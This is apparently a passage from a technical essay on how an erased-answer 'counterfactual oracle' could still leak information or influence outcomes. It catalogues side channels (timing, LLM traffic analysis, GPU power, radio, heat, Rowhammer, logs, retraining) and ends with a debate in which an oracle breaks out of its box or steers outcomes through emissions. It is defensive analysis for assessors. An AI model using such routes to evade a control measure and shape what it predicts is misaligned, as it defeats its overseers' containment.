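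Attempting a proof exposed a mistake in the earlier work that testing had not revealed. The copies of the kernel still share a little data, and Ge and colleagues had tried to put the part of the cache that holds it into a known state by reading all of the data at every switch. Buckley and colleagues realised that ordinary memory accesses cannot reliably do this unless one knows the processor's exact rules for replacing cached data.

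In November 2025, two theses from the same research group extended this work. Nair (2025), in *Updating L4v Invariants to Aid Time Protection Proofs*, worked on kernel properties that the proof needs, and Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, worked on extending the result to the C code. The original plan broke existing seL4 proofs in about 685 places, beyond those the team had already repaired, so the team changed its approach. In September 2026, Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reported that the key proof for the kernel's abstract specification was still in progress, so seL4 still has no complete proof that includes time, thirteen years after the original information-flow proof.

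Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that one RISC-V platform now has all the features the group found missing from Intel and Arm processors.

Even the complete proof would initially cover only a single processor core and domains that never communicate, but a predictor has to send its answers to somebody. Even one-way communication can leak information backwards. If one domain may write to a shared piece of memory and another may only read it, reading changes what is in the cache, and the writer can detect this by timing its own accesses. In measurements that Sison presented, copying the data between separate pieces of memory closed this channel, with an overhead of roughly 19–34% for each page of memory copied.

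### Spectre

Timing was at least a known omission from the seL4 proof. In January 2018, Paul Kocher and other researchers disclosed Spectre, which exploited speculative execution, a processor behavior that most programmers' models did not include at all.

When a program reaches a check whose result isn't ready yet, a modern processor saves time by guessing the result and carrying on. If the guess was wrong, it discards the work and returns to the check. The discarded work leaves no trace in the registers or memory in a programmer's model.

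Some programs check whether a requested position lies inside a list before reading it. An attacker can exploit such a program by first making many valid requests, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will pass. The attacker then requests the position of a secret outside the list. While the check is pending, the processor reads the secret and, following the program's next instruction, uses its value to choose another memory location to read. When the check fails, the processor discards both results, but the second location's contents remain in the cache. The attacker then times a read from each candidate location, and the fast read shows which location was cached and therefore what the secret is.

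The program itself is correct, and a programmer could have proved that it never returns anything from outside the list. The attack also weakened security engineers' traditional reason for considering covert channels less threatening than side channels. A covert channel needs a cooperating sender inside the system, but Buckley and colleagues note that Spectre builds the sender out of fragments of innocent code. Time protection can stop the cache from carrying the secret to another domain, but it doesn't stop the processor from reading the secret.

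### Hertzbleed

Cryptographers protect programs against timing attacks by writing constant-time code, which executes the same instructions and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is, so that the program takes the same number of clock cycles every time. In 2022 Yingchen Wang and colleagues disclosed Hertzbleed, an attack on constant-time code.

A program that needs N cycles takes N/f seconds, where f is the processor's clock frequency. Constant-time code keeps N fixed, but f can still depend on the secret. Power use varies slightly with the data being processed, partly because some data makes more of the circuits switch between 0 and 1. When a processor reaches its power limit, it lowers its frequency, so a computation that draws more power runs more slowly. Three billion cycles take 1 second at 3 gigahertz and about 1.01 seconds at 2.97 gigahertz. Someone elsewhere on the network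 can detect such a difference by averaging the response times of many requests.

Wang and colleagues recovered complete secret keys from constant-time implementations of SIKE, an encryption scheme, by timing the replies. They sent inputs that made the processor work on a long run of zeros if their guess about part of the key was right. The zeros lowered the power draw, which let the processor run faster and reply slightly sooner.

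Security engineers had known since the 1990s that power draw can reveal secrets, and manufacturers advertised that their processors changed frequency. The data, power, frequency and running time could all have been familiar nodes in a causal graph, but the programmers' model lacked the arrows that joined them into a path.

Hertzbleed also shows why it is hard to separate physical channels from computational ones. Buckley and colleagues leave power and temperature out of their proof because exploiting them generally requires being near the machine. But a processor can turn a difference in power into a difference in time that a distant observer can measure. Their theorem requires that the time certain operations take depend only on listed parts of the hardware state. A processor whose frequency still reflected the previous program's power draw would not meet that requirement.

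### From leaked secrets to changed outcomes

A no-influence proof for a predictor also covers only the variables in its model. The seL4 proof exposed the object-deletion channel because its model included the relevant state, but it could not have exposed the cache channel, whose state the model left out. Before relying on a causal cut, an assessor should check which parts of the machine the graph contains. A variable called "time" isn't enough if it counts cycles in the model while an observer measures seconds.

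The measured rates are harder to apply to a predictor. In the seL4 experiments, the researchers wrote both the sender and the receiver, and the receiver knew which parts of the cache to watch. The people and markets around a predictor are rarely set up to decode a signal, so a channel that carries 395 bits per second to a purpose-built receiver may have no effect on a company's profit. But a large effect may need very little information. The technician's rumour started from roughly one bit, the fact that the machine was still busy.

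Noninterference is in one way stricter than necessary for a predictor, because it forbids any difference in what Low observes, even one that would never affect the outcome. If Low included everything that could affect the company's profit, noninterference would guarantee that the computation could not change the profit. But Low would then have to include the technician and the investors, and a proof about an operating system covers only the programs that the system runs.

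## The routes out of a running predictor

To judge whether a side channel matters, an assessor needs to know what the computation changes, what carries that change out of the machine, what could receive it, and how much gets through at what distance. Security researchers have measured most of these routes, including several since 2024 on language-model services and graphics processors (GPUs), which a modern predictor would probably run on.

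Some of these measurements are covert-channel experiments, in which researchers write a program to send a message and measure how many bits per second a receiver decodes. In passive experiments, the computer does its ordinary work and researchers test what an observer can infer. As with the seL4 measurements, a covert-channel rate does not reliably indicate how much an ordinary predictor leaks. It shows that the path exists and sets a lower limit on the channel's capacity, the greatest rate at which it can carry information.

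### Response time and network traffic

A predictor built on a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so longer answers take more time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that doubling the maximum number of output tokens roughly doubled the running time of Meta's Llama-3 70B. An observer who knows when a request started and finished can therefore estimate the answer's length without seeing any of it.

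The wording of an answer can also affect its speed. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is quicker than generating them one by one. The service outputs the guesses together, up to the first one the large model rejects, and continues from there, so predictable text arrives faster. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, timed the encrypted traffic of open-source systems that used such methods. They could identify the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or help with code, with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language.

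Encryption also leaves the size of each packet visible, because an encrypted packet is as long as its contents plus a fixed amount. If a service sends every token as soon as it is ready, the packet sizes reveal how many characters each token has. Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn these lists of lengths back into sentences. They reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised AI agents in companies. The affected services then patched this leak.

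In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that topics can remain recognisable even when a service groups its tokens. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the size and timing of the encrypted packets. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a combined measure of precision and recall, where guessing would score about 50%. Random padding, grouping tokens and injecting extra packets each weakened the attack without stopping it.

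McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5–20% of conversations about money laundering with no false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. The projection of no false alarms is shaky, because even a classifier that made no mistakes on 11,716 unrelated questions could have a true false-alarm rate of about one in 4,000. At a ratio of 10,000 to one, that rate would produce more false alarms than correct detections.

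Later work extends the attack to more targets. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that packet sizes under speculative decoding can identify individual queries with over 90% accuracy. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 60,000 conversations with ten models and 2,838 tasks that teams of AI agents carried out together. Its classifiers identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, the question's category (of six) with 76.7%, and the team's task category (of ten) with up to 90.7%. Real traffic would be harder to classify, because the classifiers knew every possible label in advance and the 60,000 conversations came from only 60 prompts.

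These leaks matter even if the answer is erased, because it still has to travel from the predictor to the automatic system that scores it. If it crosses a network token by token, whoever runs the network can record the packet sizes. Even without a hostile observer, a company's own network monitoring may store those sizes.

### Shared caches and race conditions

A language-model service often caches the intermediate results from processing the beginning of a text, in case another request begins the same way. Providers say they keep these results for between five minutes and 24 hours. If customers share this cache, a request that begins with somebody else's recent text finishes sooner, which reveals that somebody sent that text.

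Sun and Xiao (2026) showed in *Where the Savings Go* that one proposed defence, delaying the quick reply so that it looks like a slow one, isn't enough. The service processes requests in a queue, so when it skips work on one request, every request behind it moves forward. On an NVIDIA L40S GPU, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68–69 milliseconds earlier. An observer can therefore detect the match by timing their own unrelated requests.

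Sun and Xiao then replayed real traffic on one machine at up to half its capacity. They could detect in a single attempt whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache, with the answer "cached" at least 98 percentage points more likely when the text was there than when it wasn't. Reducing that difference to 10 points required random delays averaging roughly ten times the time shift they were hiding.

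This route can only confirm guesses. Suppose an automatic scorer sends an erased forecast to a shared language-model service to check its format, and the forecast enters the service's cache. To confirm a guess, another customer would have to supply exactly the same text, which is hard for a long, free-form answer but easy for a standard report in which only the forecast varies.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), another survey, explains that GPUs that customers take turns using can also leak information when they switch between programs, through leftover register contents and small delays. An attack called Leaky DNN used the delays to recover the dimensions of a neural network's layers.

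Information can also travel from the hardware into the computation. In a race condition, a program's result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Suppose a computer adds numbers as other processors deliver them and rounds each sum to three significant digits. If 100 arrives before two 0.4s, rounding removes each 0.4 and the total is 100. If the two 0.4s arrive first, they make 0.8 and the total rounds to 101.

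The order of arrival can depend on how hot or busy the machine is. A predictor with this flaw would receive unintended traces of its own hardware's condition. Its answers would also carry those traces out, since their last digit would vary with the load.

### Power lines and power readings

A processor draws more current when it is busy, and the variation travels back along the computer's power cable. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) used a program to vary a processor's workload and measured the current from outside. They received 1,000 bits per second on the line feeding the computer's outlet and 10 bits per second at the building's main electrical panel. Their signal stayed below 24 kilohertz, while US limits on the electrical noise a device may put into the mains begin at 150 kilohertz or above. A computer can therefore meet those limits and still leak data this way.

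*From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes a distinctive pattern in the power drawn by a GPU running a language model: high while it processes the question, lower while it writes the answer, and lowest when it is idle. These changes add up across servers, racks and whole data centres. An electricity meter outside the building could detect them, although thousands of GPUs working on different questions would make the pattern from any single answer hard to pick out. The changes in demand also affect the grid, whether or not anybody reads the meter.

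The duration of a power peak may reveal more than its height. In the Llama-3 measurements, average power rose with the number of prompts up to about 325, then levelled off at 2.8 kilowatts, while the running time kept growing.

Many GPUs report their own power use to software, so a receiver may not need a sensor. *Energon* (2025) found that each language model it tested on data-centre GPUs had its own pattern of power consumption. In response, NVIDIA recommended turning off these reports on GPUs that several users share.

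Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, used GPU power draw to learn about the text a model had processed. They studied models that compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers, called the recurrent state. They ran such a model inside a partition of an NVIDIA A100, a hardware division meant to keep users apart, where it answered requests containing nothing private. From an ordinary account elsewhere on the machine, they could see only the power draw of the whole GPU. They used it to infer the age of the person whose earlier text was in the model's state, more accurately than by guessing from the training labels.

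The attack needed repeated requests, careful calibration and reference conversations. The researchers tested it only on victims they had set up. The attack is still more relevant to predictors than PowerHammer, because the leaking program was not written to send anything. Differences in power use can also cause differences in timing, as in Hertzbleed.

### Radio emission

Changing currents radiate, and one of several strong sources in a computer is the voltage regulator, which tops up the processor's supply every one to four microseconds. Sehatbakhsh, Yilmaz and colleagues, in *A New Side-Channel Vulnerability on Modern Computers*, found that the regulator emits a strong radio signal when the processor is busy and a weak one when it is idle. They tested six laptops with a program that switched between the two states to send data. The highest rate was 3,700 bits per second, to a probe 10 centimetres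 away. With a larger antenna, the rate was 1,110 bits per second at 2.5 metres and 821 bits per second through an office wall 35 centimetres thick.

The receiver for the short-range test was pocket-sized and cost less than $30. With similar equipment, an observer could, without access to a predictor's logs, measure how long it works on a question. When Sehatbakhsh and colleagues turned off both of the processor's power-saving systems, the regulator emitted a strong signal constantly, regardless of the program's activity.

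The wires between processor and memory radiate too. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) used a program that switched memory traffic on and off to send 1,000 bits per second over three metres, with 2–4% of the bits arriving wrong. At about a tenth of the speed, the signal crossed seven metres without errors.

Radio emission can also depend on individual instructions. In *A Practical Methodology for Measuring the Side-Channel Signal Available to the Attacker*, Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic made laptops alternate between two instructions many times a second and measured the radio signal at the alternation frequency. Addition and subtraction were nearly indistinguishable, but integer division and main memory accesses stood out.

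Callan and colleagues argue that design can greatly reduce such differences but never remove them. Even if every operation flips the same total number of bits, different data flips bits in different wires, which are in different places. Masking the differences also requires extra circuits, and the chip must always take as long as the slowest case and draw its peak power.

The evidence for AI hardware is newer and thinner. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found that emissions from an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card running a language model leaked information 100 centimetres away, through glass. They call this part of their work exploratory. Their stronger results, on recovering a neural network's weights, came from a probe held close to the chip of a much smaller device.

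NATO governments grade equipment by the distance at which its emissions stop being useful to an eavesdropper. This is 1 metre for Zone 0, 20 metres for Zone 1, 120 metres for Zone 2 and 1,200 metres for Zone 3. According to *Side Channels*, ordinary commercial equipment usually tests as Zone 2. Power cables can extend the range by picking up the radio signal and carrying it into nearby buildings. The chapter also says that governments spent billions on shielding before realising that almost nobody uses these attacks except on high-value targets that an opponent can get very close to. A predictor of share prices might well be such a target.

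### Heat, sound and light

Heat is by far the slowest of these routes. *BitWhisper* (2015) describes a channel between two neighbouring computers, where one warms up and the other detects the change with its motherboard's temperature sensors. The channel carried 1–8 bits per hour over distances up to 40 centimetres. At that rate, a program could send 4 to 32 bits during a four-hour prediction, and 32 bits is enough for a four-letter word. Even without decoding anything, the neighbouring machine responds to heat by speeding up its fans or slowing its processor when it gets too warm.

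Sound is faster. *LED-it-GO* (2017) lists 900 bits per hour for fan noise, or one bit every four seconds, and 10,000 bits per hour for hard disk noise. Power supplies also make a faint noise that varies with the load. In *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020), this noise carried up to 40 bits per second within a metre, and 5 bits per second at six metres from one computer. A phone on a desk could pick up such signals, and a technician could notice that the fans had been loud for hours.

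The light on a hard drive can send data even faster to a camera or light sensor that has a view of it. The *LED-it-GO* experiments reached 4,000 bits per second by making the light blink.

### Disturbed memory

In the routes so far, somebody or something outside the program could learn from what it does. A computation can also change data directly. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge that slowly leaks away, so the hardware regularly refreshes every row of cells, about every 32 milliseconds in recent GPU memory. Repeatedly activating one row drains charge from the rows beside it. If a cell there loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips, an effect engineers call Rowhammer.

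Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found only eight, and none on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080. But a single flip reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56–80%. It changed the highest exponent bit of one of the model's weights. In the models' 16-bit format, turning that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536.

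The attacks then improved quickly. GPUHammer's rate works out at 16 flips per gigabyte, and the best of the next three attacks reached 758. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards.

NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting memory as the main defence. It stores extra bits with each small block of data so that the hardware can repair one flip in a block and detect two. But the GPUThor experiments found 387 blocks with two flips and 2 with three across the four cards when correction was turned off. The hardware can treat three flips as one and "correct" the block to the wrong value. With correction turned on, the attack caused an unrepairable error on the A6000 about once an hour, and each error left the GPU unusable until somebody reset it. The attack could also give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

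A predictor is very unlikely to do this by accident. The researchers designed their memory access patterns to get past the caches and the memory's built-in defences, whereas an ordinary program that needs the same data repeatedly usually reads it from a cache without accessing the memory row. The trend still matters for a predictor whose activity came under some pressure to affect its surroundings. A flipped bit could change the record of an outcome or the program that computes the score, if either sat in vulnerable memory, without any person or market responding to a signal.

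### Copies of an erased answer

An erasure event hides an answer from people but doesn't destroy it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the automatic scorer has to keep the answer until the outcome is final. If the answer predicts a share price in three months' time, it has to be stored for three months. During that period, a nightly backup may copy it, a crash report may include it, or an administrator may open the file by mistake.

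Fu and colleagues mention one such accident from 2026, in which a misconfigured server made hundreds of millions of AI assistant messages from tens of millions of users publicly readable. The recurrent state they studied is a less obvious copy of a conversation. If an operator deletes a fact from the visible conversation but the service keeps using the same state, that state still contains the fact's contribution, mixed with everything else. In their tests, private facts remained recoverable from the state after the conversation had moved on to public subjects.

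Even the score reveals part of the answer. Under squared error, a logged score of −4 and a published profit of 8 mean that the erased answer was either 6 or 10. This information comes too late to affect that year's profit, but it could change how investors respond to the next forecast.

Stored answers can also reach later predictors through training. The counterfactual oracle learns only from erased episodes, so its erased answers help shape the next version. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a model's outputs can pass on traits that nobody would detect by reading those outputs. They gave a language model a liking for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed anything that wasn't a number, and trained a second model on the result. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally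 disappeared if the two models had different base models.

If developers trained a successor to imitate a file of erased profit forecasts, and both versions had the same base model, the successor might learn more from the numbers than how to forecast. Checking that the file contains no sentences or secrets would not rule this out.

### Asking a second oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators who still want an answer after an erasure against putting the same question to a second oracle. If E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the first and second oracles' answers, the operators want to know 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome if nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle is rewarded whenever E₁ occurs, so its best answer is 𝔼(F | E₁), an average that includes cases where people read the second oracle's answer and act on it.

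Take the simulated company that earns 6 without a forecast, and suppose each answer has a 1% chance of erasure. If the operators ask a second oracle after an erasure but never a third, the second oracle's best answer is 6, and publishing it produces a profit of 7.8. The first oracle's best answer is then

0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 ≈ 7.78.

The result is worse if the operators keep asking fresh copies until one answer is not erased, because a forecast is always published. Identical copies can then agree only on 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the erasures were supposed to rule out.

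The second question can arise unintentionally. A job scheduler might restart a run that appeared to fail, an engineer might repeat it to investigate a bug, or another company might put the same question to its own copy of the predictor. If the computation is deterministic and the inputs are the same, each gets exactly the answer that the first system erased. Deleting every file would not prevent this, because the predictor and the question are enough to reproduce the answer.

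### How many bits a response time reveals

Suppose a predictor places a company's profit in one of 16 equally likely bands. Identifying the band takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. It also writes an explanation that is twice as long for the four lowest bands, so the computer takes 20 seconds for those bands and 10 seconds for the other twelve. The operators erase the band and the explanation, but the server's log keeps the response time.

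An entry of 20 seconds leaves four possible bands. Choosing among them would take another 2 bits, so the entry has revealed 2 of the 4. An entry of 10 seconds leaves twelve bands and reveals 4 − log₂ 12 ≈ 0.42 bits. The longer time occurs in a quarter of cases, so on average the log reveals

¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.42 ≈ 0.81 bits.

This is only about a fifth of the answer, but it tells an investor whether the predictor expects a bad year.

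Other work on the server would make the times less reliable. Suppose one entry in ten shows the wrong time, 20 seconds instead of 10 or the reverse. The log then shows 20 seconds in 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of cases. If H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an event with probability p happens, the average leak is H(0.3) − H(0.1) ≈ 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 bits, about half of what it would be without the noise.

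An assessor will rarely know how a predictor's answers relate to its running times, but can still use the log's precision to calculate the most information an entry could carry. Times from 10 to 20 seconds, rounded to whole seconds, can take 11 values, so one entry can carry at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. If the log records milliseconds, there are about 10,000 possible values and the limit rises to about 13.3 bits, more than three times the information in the answer. The extra capacity could carry information that was never in the answer, such as the predictor's confidence or its forecast for another company.

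The ceilings for separate entries and separate routes add up. Armstrong and O'Rourke make a similar point about oracles restricted to short messages. Even if the operators believe that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, two oracles giving 5 bits each can together produce a 10-bit message whose safety nobody has judged. An assessor who sets a limit on leakage should therefore apply it to the total from all routes and all related runs.

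### The inventory

In the table, "deliberate" means that researchers wrote a program to send the signal or cause the disturbance, and "ordinary" means that the computer was doing its usual work. The figures come from different machines and receivers, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Carrier | What the computation varies | Possible receivers | Sender | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
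| Timing and size of network packets | Length and predictability of the answer | Network operator, monitoring software | Ordinary | McDonald and Bar Or: topic recognisable, with scores above 98% for 17 of 28 models, from anywhere on the network path |
| Shared language-model cache | Which texts the service has recently processed | Other customers of the service | Ordinary | Sun and Xiao: one attempt detects a text of 256 tokens or more, over the network |
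| Order of operations (race condition) | Which operation finishes first | The predictor itself, readers of its answer | Ordinary | No rate; depends on the program |
| Power line | Processor workload | Meter, sensor on the cable | Deliberate | Guri and colleagues: 1,000 bits/s at the outlet's line, 10 bits/s at the building's panel |
| GPU power readings | Data and operations in the model | Other accounts on the machine | Ordinary | Fu and colleagues: a user's age, across a hardware partition |
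| Radio from the voltage regulator | Busy and idle periods | Nearby radio receiver | Deliberate | Sehatbakhsh and colleagues: 3,700 bits/s at 10 cm, 1,110 at 2.5 m, 821 through a wall |
| Radio from the memory wires | Memory traffic | Nearby radio receiver | Deliberate | Guri: 1,000 bits/s at 3 m, about 100 at 7 m |
| Radio from a GPU | Operations in the model | Nearby radio receiver | Ordinary | Horvath and colleagues: leakage at 1 m, through glass |
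| Heat | Processor workload | Sensors and fans of the next computer | Deliberate | *BitWhisper*: 1–8 bits/hour, up to 40 cm |
| Sound from the power supply | Processor workload | Phone, microphone, technician | Deliberate | *POWER-SUPPLaY*: up to 40 bits/s within 1 m, 5 bits/s at 6 m |
| Light from the hard drive | Disk activity | Camera, light sensor | Deliberate | *LED-it-GO*: up to 4,000 bits/s, with a view of the light |
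| Charge in memory cells | How often the program activates a memory row | Data in neighbouring rows | Deliberate | GPUThor, by Lin and colleagues: 72,000–377,000 flips per gigabyte |
| Logs, backups and training data | Everything the system stores | Staff, intruders, later predictors | Ordinary | Up to the whole answer, for as long as a copy exists |
| A second run | Nothing; the same computation happens again | Whoever reads the second answer | Ordinary | The whole answer, if the computation is deterministic |

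## When a leak can change the predicted outcome

Most leaks from a running predictor don't change the quantity it is predicting. If it is forecasting a company's profit, for example, a phone on the desk may pick up noise from the computer's power supply without affecting that profit.

### Three conditions for influence

A leak can influence the outcome only if a receiver responds to it, the response affects the outcome, and the effect differs predictably between computations the predictor could perform. Ruling out any one of these conditions rules out influence by that route.

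A radio signal that crosses an office wall into an empty storeroom can't change the predicted outcome, because nothing there receives it. Even if there is a receiver, it may respond too late. For example, if the technician's rumour starts after the accountants have closed the books, it can't change that year's profit.

The third condition can fail in two ways. First, the effect may be the same whatever the predictor does. For example, if a computer always runs for an hour at full power and warms its room by two degrees, a good forecast of the room's temperature has to include those two degrees, but the predictor can't change them by computing differently. Second, the effect may differ between computations, but nobody could know beforehand which computation leads to which result.

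In the notation of the counterfactual oracle, the third condition requires two patterns of computation, c and c′, for which the distributions P(F | E, c) and P(F | E, c′) differ. The distributions may have the same mean, as they did for patterns A and B in the profit example. The condition does not require the predictor to understand the effect. Whether planning or training would find the effect is a separate question.

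### The argument over butterfly effects

AI safety researchers argued about the third condition in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Armstrong, who later helped design the counterfactual oracle, asked how to build an AI that would do a small job, such as making a few paperclips, and otherwise leave the world much as it was. In his proposal, one AI writes the program for a second AI. A random event usually lets the program through but occasionally erases it, and the first AI's penalty depends on how much the world would differ between the two cases.

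The two worlds always differ in countless tiny ways, so Armstrong suggested coarse-graining, which means comparing them only on a long list of measurements, such as every country's GDP. Worlds with nearly the same measurements count as the same world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an AI facing a huge penalty would always choose something that counts as the null action (doing nothing), but that many different behaviours count. The AI could vary the radiation its circuits give off, or the moments when its display lights up, to serve its other goals. Yudkowsky argued that sealing the box wouldn't solve this, because even a change in which transistors fire will spread into larger and larger effects.

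Paul Christiano replied that the penalty depends on what the AI believes. The AI will give any claim about the outside world almost the same probability whichever way the electrons in its circuits move. A chaotic system with plenty of random input settles into a stable distribution of outcomes, and one more small disturbance does not change that distribution.

Armstrong's post had already distinguished two ways of measuring a difference. Suppose running the AI moves a hurricane, but nobody can tell from where to where. A direct estimate of the difference between the worlds with and without the AI will be large, because a hurricane strikes different places in each. Armstrong's penalty instead compares the estimated chance of a hurricane on each coast with the AI to the estimated chance without it, and these estimates are nearly identical.

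Yudkowsky answered with an example in which someone asks an oracle whether a program ever stops running. The oracle answers yes, which makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle foresees this, so it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can, to make the world match the one in which it never answered.

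Christiano thought that foreseeing whether a sneeze would cause or prevent a hurricane would take an extraordinary amount of knowledge. Whether a hurricane forms is like the XOR of a million events, a function that flips between yes and no whenever any one of them changes. If even one of the other events is random, the sneeze can help cause or prevent the hurricane without changing its probability.

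A commenter called wedrifid objected that in Yudkowsky's example the laws of physics lead from the sneeze to clear skies and from no sneeze to a hurricane, and that the "background probability" exists only in the mind of somebody who doesn't know what will happen. Christiano answered that the penalty refers to the beliefs of an agent with limited computing power, so it is enough that the agent doesn't know. For a deterministic universe, Christiano cited Yao's XOR lemma, a theorem in complexity theory that if each of many bits is somewhat hard to compute, their XOR is extremely hard to guess better than chance.

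Christiano's argument is stronger than wedrifid's when applied to a predictor. The third condition depends on whether one computation makes a hurricane more likely than another. A sneeze can cause a hurricane, as wedrifid says, but a chaotic effect like this will raise some scores and lower others without giving any computation a better average score.

wedrifid then gave an example with much less chaos in it. The answer about the program amounts to a proof of a theorem, and physicists need the theorem to develop a new source of energy. The oracle could plausibly foresee this. Yudkowsky agreed that a single predictable effect was all the argument needed, and offered another: the answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner, and the oracle moves heaven and earth to reunite them.

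Christiano answered these examples differently, by suggesting that the penalty could cover only the world outside the box during the next hour. After thirty minutes the operators would destroy everything in the box except a register holding the answer, which they wouldn't read until the hour was over. Yudkowsky asked whether all the safety in this plan came from the one-hour horizon, the short answer and the destroyed computer, and none from the measure of impact. Christiano described the plan as just a formal version of "stay in the box", and said the argument was meant to show that butterfly effects from moving electrons were not a problem.

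In all the counter-examples, the answer affects the outcome because somebody reads it, and a causal cut removes that path. Erasing the answer still leaves the two leaks Yudkowsky originally raised, radiation and timing. Radiation that only stirs the air can affect the outcome only through the weather, where Christiano's argument is strong. But someone waiting for a display may notice its timing, and people respond to a long delay in fairly regular ways.

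Christiano's schedule fixes when anyone sees the answer, but it depends on an AI whose objective ignores everything after the first hour. A predictor of a share price in three months is scored on a result long after that hour. Christiano also doubted that anyone could define "the inside of the box" precisely enough for an AI to use the definition.

### How quickly an XOR hides one bit

The XOR argument uses bits B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ. Suppose a hurricane forms if an odd number of them equal 1. The predictor's computation sets B₀. The other bits are independent, and each Bᵢ equals 1 with probability pᵢ.

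Replace each bit with a sign, +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1. The product of all the signs is −1 exactly when an odd number of bits equal 1, so it tells us whether a hurricane forms. The average sign of bit i is (1 − pᵢ) − pᵢ = 1 − 2pᵢ. Averages of independent quantities multiply, so the average product for all the bits except B₀ is

Q = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂)…(1 − 2pₙ).

If B₀ = 0, the average over all the bits is Q and the chance of a hurricane is (1 − Q)/2. If B₀ = 1, the average is −Q and the chance is (1 + Q)/2. Flipping B₀ therefore changes that chance by exactly Q.

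Suppose the predictor is 99% sure of every other bit, so each pᵢ is 0.01 and each factor is 0.98. With one other bit, flipping B₀ shifts the chance of a hurricane by 98 percentage points. With 10 others the shift is 82 points, and with 100 it is 13. With 1,000 it is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7 in a billion.

wedrifid and Christiano disagreed about how much knowledge it would take to beat this. Christiano first said that one needs nearly perfect information about nearly all the other events. wedrifid corrected this: any information at all about every one of them is enough to make the shift more than zero. That is true, since Q is zero only if some pᵢ is exactly one half. But Christiano replied that the shift falls exponentially with the number of poorly known events, and the numbers bear this out. To keep a shift of 50 points with 1,000 other bits, the predictor would have to be about 99.965% sure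 of each.

An XOR would give a hurricane roughly a 50% chance every time, unlike real weather. Christiano claimed that the argument still works for any outcome sensitive enough to many inputs. The independence of the inputs matters more than the XOR form. If every bit except B₀ came with an exact copy, each pair would cancel and the hurricane would depend on B₀ alone, however uncertain the bits were.

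### Effects that add up and receivers that amplify

Many outcomes depend on a total. Suppose F = L + N, where L is the predictor's contribution and N is everyone else's. If N is independent of L, raising L by one unit raises the expected outcome by one unit. Uncertainty about N makes this effect harder to see in any single case, but doesn't make it smaller.

An election is an intermediate case. If 1,000 other voters each toss a fair coin, one more vote changes the chance of a yes majority by about 2.5 percentage points, which is the chance that the others tie. If the outcome were instead the XOR of all the votes, the extra vote would not change the chance of either result.

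The argument also fails if a receiver amplifies the leak in a consistent direction. The weather amplifies small disturbances but scrambles them, whereas the technician's rumour is always bad news. Thresholds, alarms and automatic trading rules can be just as consistent, because they are built to respond to a particular signal and ignore noise.

A capable system might also be able to choose which kind of route it uses. AI Impacts, a research group, makes this point about pinball, where chaos limits how far ahead any player can predict the ball. An AI could still beat people by reacting faster, or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the board. The equivalent for a predictor would be to influence the outcome through the technician instead of the weather.

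### Electricity as a route that adds up

A predictor of local electricity prices is a good test case because its computer adds to electricity demand. In a wholesale market, the price depends on the cost of the next generator needed to meet total demand, so the computer's power use can change the price being predicted. The market itself is the receiver of this leak, so the effect doesn't depend on anyone noticing or decoding it, and hiding the forecast doesn't prevent it.

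This leaves the third condition, which depends on how far the predictor can vary its load. The easiest way to vary it is to think for longer. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured the energy a language model used on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Each problem took 313.2 kilojoules with step-by-step thinking and 178.2 without it. The energy per token was almost the same, so nearly all of the difference came from writing 75% more tokens.

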